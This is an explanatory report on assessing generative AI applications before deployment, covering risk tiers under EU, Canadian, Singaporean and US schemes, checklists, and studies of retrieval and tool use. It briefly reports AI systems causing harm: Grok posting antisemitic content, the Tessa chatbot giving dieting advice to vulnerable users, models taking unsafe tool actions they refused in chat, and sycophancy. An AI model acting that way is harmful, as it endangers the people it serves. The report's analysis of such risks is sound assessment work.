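# Risk assessment of generative AI applications before deployment

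## What is assessed before release, and why the effort varies with risk

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, assessors try to judge what harm a generative AI application could do, to whom, and how likely that harm is. This is harder than ordinary software testing. A generative model can give different answers to the same question, so one good answer proves little, and nobody can list in advance everything that people will type into it. Testers therefore try a sample of questions, users and settings, and infer from the results how the application will behave in other cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world, and gives the variety of uses as one cause.

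### The model and the application

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, images, audio, code or actions. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. An application is a product that puts a generative model to a particular use, with its own instructions, data, filters and users. The deployer, the organisation that puts an application into use, often played no part in training the model. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction between model and application. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a "general-purpose AI model" as something that developers can build into many different "AI systems".

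Three invented applications could all run on the same model. A furniture retailer has an internal assistant for writing marketing copy. Staff give it a product sheet, it drafts a description, and an employee edits the draft before it goes on the website. A health service offers a chatbot to patients. They describe their symptoms, and it advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department, with no clinician monitoring the conversation. A logistics company runs a warehouse robot. A supervisor gives an order in plain words, a generative model turns it into a sequence of movements, and the robot carries them out among workers.

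The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the usual parts of a text application. These are the model, a system prompt containing the deployer's standing instructions, a filter that screens what users type, and another that screens what the model produces. The application often also has a knowledge base from which it fetches documents.

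### What the product adds to the model

A product can be harmful even if its model passed the developer's safety tests, because those tests did not cover the parts that the deployer adds. Connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems creates more places where something can fail, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which covers a project that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms.

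Instructions alone can make a chatbot produce harmful output. Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. xAI had an interest in that explanation, and Czopek thinks that Grok's training probably played a part too.

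Added data can also affect risk, though less obviously. Many applications look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It can make answers more accurate. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without added text and then with five Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, but barely changed for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the passages were harmless. In one case, a model used a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit.

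Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly in a later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and knew exactly which ones contained the harmful answer. Their five open models answered between 6% and 26% of the harmful questions correctly without documents, and between 41% and 91% when one of the documents contained the answer. When the documents were merely on the same topic, unsafe answers stayed at about the baseline or below it for three models and rose for two. So the claim that harmless documents make a safe model unsafe holds only for some models. The evidence that models pass on harmful material from their documents looks much stronger, and a deployer who has not read the whole knowledge base should worry about that risk first.

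Tools let a model act as well as write, for example by sending a payment, changing a record or moving a gripper. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, written for plain chat and for a model with tools, and counted forbidden actions such as a call that lacks a required approval. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action once tools were available. The tool versions named the tools, so phrasing may explain part of the gap. The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical and reports no violations in chat and rates as high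 as 85% with tools. For the warehouse robot, a refusal in chat is therefore poor evidence about what the arm will do.

The safety of an output depends partly on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models of the time and had an LLM judge score it on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a description of a particular person. Scores for identical answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was given a description of a highly vulnerable user, with several problems at once such as debt, illness and isolation. Adding up to five personal facts to the question did not close the gap. The study did not validate the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

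Which errors matter depends on the setting. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of Singapore's government technology agency, compares a maker of aerospace parts with a companion chatbot. The manufacturer may not care about hateful content but cannot accept an invented technical figure, while an occasional invention is tolerable in the chatbot and hateful content is not. The setting also includes oversight, which *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) lists with users, conditions and purpose among the things that tests of a model on its own miss.

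Not every addition makes a model worse. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on their own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work over several steps or several copies of it. The study included 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed measured safety by less than two percentage points on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the splitting dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The effect also varied by model. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A deployer could not have predicted either change from the bare model's score, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its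 own test.

Testing the model itself is still useful. An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without documents mostly remained the safest when given documents. According to *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026), general weaknesses, such as security failures and a tendency to produce harmful content, should be assessed in the model, whereas benefit depends largely on how the model is later used. A deployer can also reduce risk as well as add to it. Goh and colleagues point out that requiring users to log in may deter attacks on a chatbot that did badly in testing.

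### Harm, severity and likelihood

An ethics-related impact is harm or unfairness to people, such as injury, discrimination, deception, loss of privacy or loss of control over a decision. The people affected may not be the users. IMDA notes that doctors use a diagnosis application, but its mistakes affect patients. The term is broader than the AI Act's "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For example, furniture advertising that demeans some of its readers has an ethics-related impact but would hardly count as a serious incident.

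Risk combines how bad a possible harm would be (its severity) with how probable it is (its likelihood). The AI Act defines risk the same way but gives no formula for combining the two, and assessors often place both on a grid and read off "low", "medium" or "high". It helps to specify the period the likelihood covers, because rare failures add up with use. For example, a symptom chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations will do so about ten times over a million conversations.

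IMDA gives factors that raise the severity of harm and factors that raise its likelihood. Severity rises when the application is used in a field such as health, affects vulnerable people, is open to the public, or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when no human checks the output or there is too much of it to check, when users can type anything, and when the task is complex. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, also raises likelihood because it can weaken the model's safeguards.

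The marketing-copy assistant scores low on these factors because the worst it could plausibly produce is a false or offensive claim, and an employee reads each draft. The symptom chatbot scores high on nearly all of them. The robot can injure someone, but how likely that is depends heavily on things outside the model, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop.

All of these ratings assume a particular use. In law, the starting point is the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the application. Under the AI Act, this includes statements in advertisements and instructions. The Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the retailer's staff began pasting job applications into the marketing-copy assistant and asking which candidate sounded best, the old assessment would no longer apply, even though the software had not changed.

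### Matching the effort to the risk

A risk tier is a group of applications that assessors judge to be similarly risky and assess in the same depth. Much regulation uses such tiers. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes the AI Act as stricter rules for higher risk. According to the page, the vast majority of applications, including spam filters and customer-service chatbots, present no particular risk.

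*Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) recommends that, once a model exists, developers and others assess the risk of each application that uses it and try to foresee its ethics-related impact. For low-risk applications, it suggests checklists to observe how far the generated content violates pre-defined rules. For high-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis and the control of field robots, it suggests that "costly virtual sandboxing experiments" may be necessary to contain riskier actions before public release. It also calls for toolkits that let developers run their own simulated experiments to reveal problematic behaviour, an idea taken from work on language models that simulate human behaviour.

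This sketch is sensible, but it fills only three brief paragraphs of a long research agenda, which grew out of discussions among its authors, who are researchers at universities and at companies such as Google and Adobe. They propose the checklists and sandboxes as subjects for research and report no trial of either. They also give no rule for telling a low-risk application from a high-risk one, and no method for anything in between. They caution that assessment "could be resource-demanding" and had no standardised approach at the time. European standards bodies are trying to fill that gap with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance with the law.

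Testing is more expensive when the failures that matter are rare, because finding them takes more prompts. If an application fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent test prompts all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 300 prompts when the application fails once in a hundred, and about 30,000 when it fails once in ten thousand. IMDA's estimate of roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence is too low. That many prompts would reveal a failure only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000. The retailer can stop early because it can tolerate one clumsy draft in a hundred. Dangerous advice at that rate would be unacceptable for the health service, so it has to search for much rarer failures and needs clinicians to recognise them.

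For the same reason, no single pass mark (the test result an application must reach before release) suits every application. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own, and advises doing so before testing so that nobody can change the mark to fit the results.

### Two kinds of checklist, two kinds of sandbox

Chen and colleagues use "checklist" to mean rules for an application's output. For the marketing-copy assistant, such rules might forbid any price that is missing from the product sheet and any claim about health. An output test checks what an application produces against rules or answers fixed beforehand. Many organisations instead use "checklist" to mean a list of questions that a team answers about its own application, such as who is responsible for it, what data it uses and whether anyone has tested it for bias. This is a process checklist, a term IMDA uses for the AI Verify Testing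 Framework, which rests on eleven principles of AI governance. An application can still invent prices after its team has truthfully completed a process checklist, and passing every output test does not mean that anyone in the company knows who should handle complaints.

"Sandbox" also has two meanings. Chen and colleagues mean a technical sandbox, an isolated or simulated environment in which an application can act without affecting the real world. The warehouse robot might first move simulated boxes past simulated workers. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator supervises the trial of a product, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Under the AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a written plan and a time limit. The trial may take place in real-world conditions, so it can expose people to the harm that a technical sandbox is meant to prevent.

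### The kinds of evidence

An assessment can draw on:

- the application's risk tier, which follows largely from its intended purpose;
- questionnaires, either a process checklist or an impact assessment, which is a longer written study of whom the application may affect, how, and what the deployer will do about it;
- output tests, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the application fail;
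- simulation, with simulated users or in a technical sandbox;
- studies in which real people use the application under controlled conditions;
- supervised trials in real settings, sometimes beginning in shadow mode, where the application runs on real cases but its output affects nobody.

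## Sorting applications into risk tiers, and how consistently it is done

Teams sort applications into risk tiers before testing them because the tier determines how much testing each one gets. If a team puts an application in too low a tier, it may never run a test that would have exposed a fault. Tiering methods vary. European law relies mostly on lists of uses, Canada's federal government adds up points, and two guides, one from Singapore and one from the United States, leave assessors to judge severity and likelihood.

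### The EU's lists

The AI Act has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. A company works down from the highest level. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. If the application involves none of these, the company checks whether it is high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an application can be high-risk.

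An application can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a product safety law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include sorting CVs and credit scoring.

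A listed application can be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Some applications outside the high-risk class are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The rest are subject to no particular duties under the Act.

No step requires estimating a probability, so a lawyer can do most of the classification from a product description before anyone has tested the application. The drawback is that an application's behaviour hardly affects its classification. If its use is on neither list, it is not high-risk, even if it behaves very badly.

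The lists also need interpreting, and the official guidelines for doing so are unfinished. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, and closed the consultation on 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the adoption date, but no final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding; the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

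Two law firms already describe the draft differently. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission reads the product test broadly and that the Article 6(3) exemption may be narrower than many companies expect. William Fry thinks the Commission has resisted pressure to read the high-risk class expansively. Both can be right, since the Commission could interpret the product test broadly and still refuse to extend product law to new products. Business groups share Osborne Clarke's concern. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that they told the Commission the draft could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI.

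### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments get their tier from a questionnaire. They must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, gives the calculation:

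1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

The level determines which requirements the department must meet, such as the type of peer review and how far humans must be involved in decisions. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final result.

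Because the discount has a cutoff, a single mitigation point can change a project's level. A project with 48 risk points has 28% of the maximum, which puts it in Level II. With 62 mitigation points, it gets the discount, which lowers its score to 24% and moves it to Level I, but with 61 it stays in Level II.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a system for managing the workload of benefit claims. It had 30 risk points, and its 29 mitigation points were not enough to reduce its score, so it was rated Level I. The results page lists no peer review and no notice to the people affected for that level. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points. Thirty points would be 24% of that maximum and 18% of the present one. These percentages are not strictly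 comparable because the questions also changed, but comparing old and new assessments still requires knowing which version the department used.

The scores are reproducible only if people answer the questions in the same way, and the weights are themselves a judgement. Data questions carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact on people, and the single question about the type of decision carries 8. A system could therefore get full marks for impact and decision type, score nothing elsewhere, and reach only 36%, which is Level II. A real project that dangerous would score points in other areas too, but the scoring still gives personal data a lot of weight.

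The rule for missing information is harder to defend. If a team does not know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option. On the risk questions, a team that has not investigated its system can therefore end up in a lower tier than one that has.

### Judging severity and likelihood

The Starter Kit from Singapore's IMDA has teams rate each risk separately rather than give the application a single tier. A team lists the common ways people will use the application and checks which of five risks apply to each: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It then decides which risks are "material". A team that wants finer grades can use the severity and likelihood factors described earlier, which have no weights or cut-offs.

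IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice. Inaccuracy matters for both uses, because the chatbot could invent a condition or suggest the wrong treatment. Bias matters for triage, because the chatbot could systematically recommend less care for some groups. Leakage and hostile prompts matter less, because only staff use the chatbot. That last judgement would not apply to the health service's symptom chatbot, which is open to patients. Rating each risk separately lets a team test some risks thoroughly and others lightly. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that are not material.

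I would worry more about how IMDA describes materiality.

According to the paper, organisations generally call a risk material if bad output would have legal or reputational consequences. Safety and people's life opportunities are common but secondary considerations. This step could therefore exclude harms that nobody would sue over or report on.

In *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, Hall and Atherton (2024) recommend model tests alone for low-risk systems, model tests and red-teaming for medium-risk ones, and both of these plus structured experiments and human feedback for high-risk ones. They reason that computers can run most model tests, so an organisation can reserve its staff for the systems that need them.

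To find the tier, the assessor picks one of five levels of impact and one of five levels of likelihood, and looks up the pair in a grid adapted from a US government guide to information security risk. "High" impact includes loss of life or life-threatening injury, and "low" impact includes minor harm to individuals. Likelihood depends on the number of incidents a year:

| Likelihood | Incidents | Tier if impact is low | Tier if impact is high |
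|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | more than 100 a year | Low | High |
| High | 10 to 100 a year | Low | High |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 a year | Low | Moderate |
| Low | less than one a year, but more than one in 10 years | Low | Low |
| Very low | less than one in 10 years | Very low | Low |

### The three applications

The grid can place the same symptom chatbot in different risk tiers depending on how many people use it. Suppose the chatbot gives life-threatening advice once in 100,000 conversations. In a pilot with 50,000 conversations a year, the health service should expect one such incident every two years, which makes the chatbot low-risk and calls for model tests only. At 500,000 conversations a year it should expect five incidents, and the chatbot needs red-teaming. At two million it should expect twenty, and the chatbot needs structured experiments as well. To choose tests this way,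 the health service would have to know the failure rate before running the tests that measure it. A cautious team would start from the severity of the harm and assume a high likelihood until it has evidence.

The number of conversations does not affect the chatbot's risk tier under the AI Act. The symptom chatbot is probably high-risk, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, and European device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Both arguments would be weaker if the health service presented the chatbot as a source of general health information.

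The robot is harder to classify. Its class under the Act depends on whether the Act lists the law covering that kind of machine, whether the machine needs an outside assessment, and whether the generative model counts as a safety component. The company could argue that the speed limit and the emergency stop protect the workers, and that the model only plans movements. An authority could reply that a planning error might still injure someone. In Hall and Atherton's grid, the robot is low-risk if the company expects a serious injury less than once in ten years, so it would get model tests but no structured experiments. That is a poor result for a machine that moves among people, especially since the estimate relies on safeguards that may never have been tested together with the model.

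| Application | EU AI Act | Canada's assessment | IMDA | Hall and Atherton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing-copy assistant | Not high-risk | Out of scope | Low on most factors | Low |
| Symptom chatbot | Probably high-risk | In scope only if its advice supports an administrative decision | High for inaccuracy and bias | Low, moderate or high, depending on use |
| Warehouse robot | Depends on product law and the model's safety role | Out of scope | Out of scope, because the guide covers text applications | Low if serious injuries are very rare |

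The schemes agree about the marketing-copy assistant, which was the easy case. Some of their differences are only in scope, since Canada designed its questionnaire for government decisions, not for robots. The disagreement about the symptom chatbot is more serious, because two deployers could follow different approaches in good faith and do very different amounts of testing.

### How well assessors agree

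Even under a single scheme, many applications can be hard to classify. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business applications against the draft AI Act for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk applications in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

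Those figures are out of date because legislators changed the classification rules before they passed the Act. The Commission's examples may also settle some of the unclear cases. The sample was not random, so the percentages do not describe the market. The study is still a useful warning, because people who knew the draft well could not assign two in five of the applications to a risk tier.

Being unsure is different from disagreeing, however. To measure disagreement, researchers would give the same descriptions to several assessors, who would classify them independently, and then correct the result for chance. Suppose that two assessors each call 80% of applications low-risk but choose them at random. They will still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

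κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors would agree 68% of the time by chance, an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The appliedAI study did not measure agreement in this way, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often two assessors would put the same application in the same tier. The same test would suit language models that classify applications, but a model that puts a given application in the same tier every time could still be choosing the wrong tier.

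### The Numan workshop

A workshop held on 5 February 2026 by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), provides some evidence about how people make these judgements. It was part of AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, and included people from industry, the health service, regulation and academia, as well as patient representatives. One of the products they discussed was Nu, an AI health coach in the app of Numan, which runs a weight-loss programme. Numan regards Nu as a wellness product, and so outside device law, and wanted to know which new features would bring it under that law.

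The company described four versions in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The first gave general lifestyle support. The second also used personal data such as diet, sleep and weight. The third added blood test results that a clinician had reviewed, and the fourth remembered earlier conversations and combined everything into personal advice over time.

Participants were comfortable with general advice about food, movement and habits, but much less comfortable when Nu explained a particular patient's blood results. Personalisation troubled them mainly when it was combined with clinical data, and memory made the product look more like medical monitoring. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that features which are each low-risk can together make a product that works differently from the features taken separately. A company that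 adds one feature at a time and assesses only that feature could therefore move its product into a higher risk tier without noticing. The MHRA recommends periodic reviews of how the features interact.

In the workshop's general discussion, participants treated disclaimers and particular words as meaningful signs of whether a product was medical. Later, when they judged full product scenarios, they relied much more on what the product did and how patients would use it. They also agreed that examples of the product's output were more useful than fine distinctions of wording.

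The same advice could mean different things in different contexts. Participants in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* felt that a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps, which is ordinarily lifestyle advice, could become medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They also found it hard to distinguish between telling users that they have low iron and telling them that they are anaemic.

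This was a discussion, not an experiment. The later versions of Nu were hypothetical, and a planned demonstration failed for technical reasons. The concrete cases came after the general discussion, so participants may have changed their minds simply because they had talked for longer. Participants found no exact point at which Nu would become a medical device. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a tier assigned from a one-paragraph description. Adding sample outputs and a typical user's story to the description takes little effort.

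### When modest chatbots did harm

The best-known case is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered as an eating-disorder prevention programme. Its designers originally wrote its answers in advance, and a trial with 700 women found that it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. In May 2023, NEDA took Tessa offline after users reported that it was recommending calorie deficits and regular weigh-ins, which can make an eating disorder worse. Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, had added generative AI in an upgrade, as Wells (2023) reported for NPR in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

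Under IMDA's factors, the potential harm from Tessa would have rated as severe from the start, since it dealt with health, served vulnerable people and was open to the public. A modest tier was defensible at first because humans had written all the answers, so a harmful one was unlikely, but the upgrade made that rating obsolete. Canada's rules require a department to update its assessment when a system's functions change. Such a requirement would have helped here only if the operator had told the deployer about the upgrade.

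Other failures of low-tier applications do less damage. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline could remedy the harm by compensating the passenger, so the case gives little reason to treat every customer-service chatbot as high-risk.

General-purpose chatbots are more troubling, because no one has to assess each use people make of them. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and came to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. This was a medical use of the chatbot, whether or not its makers intended it. The doctors never saw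 his conversation, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him or whether it had warned him. A single case also cannot show how often this happens.

### Objections to tiering

Tiers can miss harms that are small for each person but affect many people. In Hall and Atherton's grid, a minor harm remains low-risk whether it happens two hundred or two million times a year. MHRA workshop participants had a similar worry about widely used medical software with a low error rate.

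IMDA partly addresses this by counting a large volume of output towards likelihood, but that does not help if the grid ignores likelihood for minor harms. It would be better to count the number of people affected as part of severity. Assessors would need to do this with restraint, because almost any popular product annoys or misinforms many people, and a top tier containing all such products would be useless for deciding where to spend money on testing.

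General chatbots are hard to sort into tiers because tiers depend on the intended purpose, and makers can leave medicine out of it. Workshop participants wanted unregulated language models to stop giving medical advice altogether. They also noted that strict limits on regulated products may drive patients to general chatbots that have no such limits. The business groups, by contrast, complained that if possible uses are enough to make a system high-risk, as they read the Commission's draft, a general-purpose chatbot could end up in nearly every category. A sensible middle course is to assess the uses that are common in practice, even if the maker disclaims them. The AI Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse offers some support for this, but it does not by itself put a chatbot in the high-risk class.

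Companies also have an incentive to choose a low tier, because a higher one takes more time and money. In the UK, makers of devices in Class I, the lowest class, certify their own products, and members of the AI Airlock's expert committee noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose when such a device enters the market. TORTUS, which sells a self-certified Class I product that turns consultations into clinical notes, tested the product for content that went beyond documentation and might influence clinical decisions. It found such content in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and about 20% with them. TORTUS itself concluded that this could move the product into Class IIa, the next class up. It published this result against its own interest, which suggests that a company can choose the wrong tier in good faith.

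Some measures guard against under-classification. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that providers must describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, and the AI Act allows fines for a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk rules. Canada publishes its assessments, so outsiders can challenge them. MHRA workshop participants proposed that makers of products just outside device law publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and what stops it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement, but patients, clinicians and competitors could compare it with what the product does.

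## Checklists and impact questionnaires

Once an application has a risk tier, someone still has to identify the specific ways it could harm people. A process checklist is the easiest way to start. Canada's questionnaire is unusual in turning a team's answers into a tier. Most checklists produce no score, and their makers mainly hope that a team will notice something it had missed, or stop before releasing something it should not.

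### The Rochester screen

The University of Rochester Medical Center (URMC), in New York State, has a short form for teams that develop or deploy AI in clinical care, education or research. The April 2026 version of URMC's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* has 27 questions in five sections, on autonomy, safety, transparency, fair performance and accountability. The team answers each with "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" and can add notes. Two rules turn the answers into a decision:

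1. If a team answers "No" or "Unclear" to more than two questions in any section, URMC recommends that it pause and contact the centre's ethics consultation service.
2. Ten questions carry a star because they concern critical safeguards, such as whether patients know they are dealing with a machine. A single "No" to one of these calls for an immediate pause and an ethics consultation.

Neither rule permanently stops a project. An "Unclear" on a starred question counts only towards the first rule, so a team that never checked whether patients can opt out is treated more leniently than one that checked and found that they can't. Canada's rule for missing answers has the same weakness.

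The two invented applications from earlier show how the rules work. URMC did not have retailers like this one in mind, but the retailer's marketing-copy assistant tests whether the form lets a harmless application through. Suppose the retailer has put a manager in charge of the copy and planned a small output test. It has not considered what else staff might use the assistant for, and it does not know how long the model's supplier keeps staff prompts. It has consulted no affected communities, knows nothing about bias in the model's training data, and has not checked how the copy reads to different groups of customers.

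The health service has been more careful with its symptom chatbot. It has consulted patients, planned tests of safety and accuracy, and set up a way to report bad advice. Patients know they are talking to a machine and can phone a nurse instead. However, no clinician monitors the conversations. The explanation of how the service uses patients' data is buried in a long user agreement, even though some users ask about mental or sexual health. Nobody has compared the advice given to different groups, although the chatbot takes age and sex into account when it judges symptoms.

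These are the numbers of "No" and "Unclear" answers, given a few further assumptions about the remaining questions. The "corrected" columns count only the worrying answers.

| Section | Marketing assistant, as written | Marketing assistant, corrected | Symptom chatbot, as written | Symptom chatbot, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (7 questions) | 2 | 1 | 2, including a starred "No" | 2, including a starred "No" |
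| Safety (6) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair performance (5) | 4, including a starred "No" | 3 | 2 | 3, including a starred question |
| Accountability (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction is necessary because "No" sometimes indicates lower risk. Three of the six safety questions are whether the tool gives medical advice, whether it predicts or diagnoses stigmatised conditions, and whether it targets people by vulnerable or marginalised status. The marketing assistant does none of these things, so it gets three "No" answers and has to pause. It also has to pause immediately because it does not use demographic features to make predictions. The symptom chatbot gives patients medical advice without supervision, which counts in its favour in the safety section.

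An ethicist reading the form would notice the problem immediately, but software that counted the answers would not detect it, and a busy team that takes the rules literally might also miss it. The previous version, URMC's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025), had the same fault. The 2026 revision renamed the fairness section from "Ensure Inclusiveness and Equity" to "Ensure Fair and Consistent Performance Standards" and dropped "ability" from the list of characteristics, but did not change the direction of the questions.

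Once corrected, the form gives a sensible result for the chatbot, which has to pause because no clinician can step in and because it uses age and sex. There may be good medical reasons for using age and sex, but they are worth discussing with someone outside the team. The marketing assistant still has to pause because of three fairness questions that hardly matter for a description of a sofa. Adding a "not applicable" column to the form would solve this.

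### TREGAI and the Question Bank

The Transparent Reporting of Ethics for Generative AI (TREGAI) checklist for research papers lets people mark a topic as not applicable and encourages them to justify doing so. Ning, Teixayavong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care*. They first searched the literature up to July 2023, found 1,417 articles and analysed 193. Of these, 41 were about text, 98 about images and 58 about structured data such as tables, with a few covering more than one kind.

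These articles discussed ethics unevenly. More than half of the articles on images and on structured data mentioned it only briefly, and they mostly presented generative AI as a way to protect privacy by producing synthetic patient data. Of the 29 articles about problems that large language models cause, 13 proposed no solution, and the others most often proposed more regulation or guidance. Doing good for patients, as distinct from avoiding harm, received little attention, so the checklist adds it to nine principles from the review, such as privacy, equity and autonomy.

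For each principle in TREGAI, authors report which issues they discuss, what solutions they offer, and where in the manuscript the discussion appears. The checklist is intended for journals, ethics boards, funders and regulators, who could send a paper back if something is missing. The judgement is therefore left to a reviewer, whereas URMC's form contains a stopping rule. A paper on the symptom chatbot could satisfy TREGAI with a thoughtful paragraph on equity, without comparing the advice the chatbot gives to different patients. Ning and colleagues suggest that the checklist could also be applied to products through their user manuals. That would make this weakness worse, since a manual is partly a sales document.

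*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 245 questions in 26 categories under eight principles. Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, started with 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's questionnaire and Microsoft's impact assessment guide. They merged duplicates and later added questions based on the AI Act and an international management standard.

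The questions have three levels, so that people in different roles can answer them. An executive might consider whether all users can understand the system's output. A manager would then say whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer would say whether the team looked for the simplest model that would do the job. Each question also belongs to a stage of development, because a team that has just started cannot say how accurate its system is.

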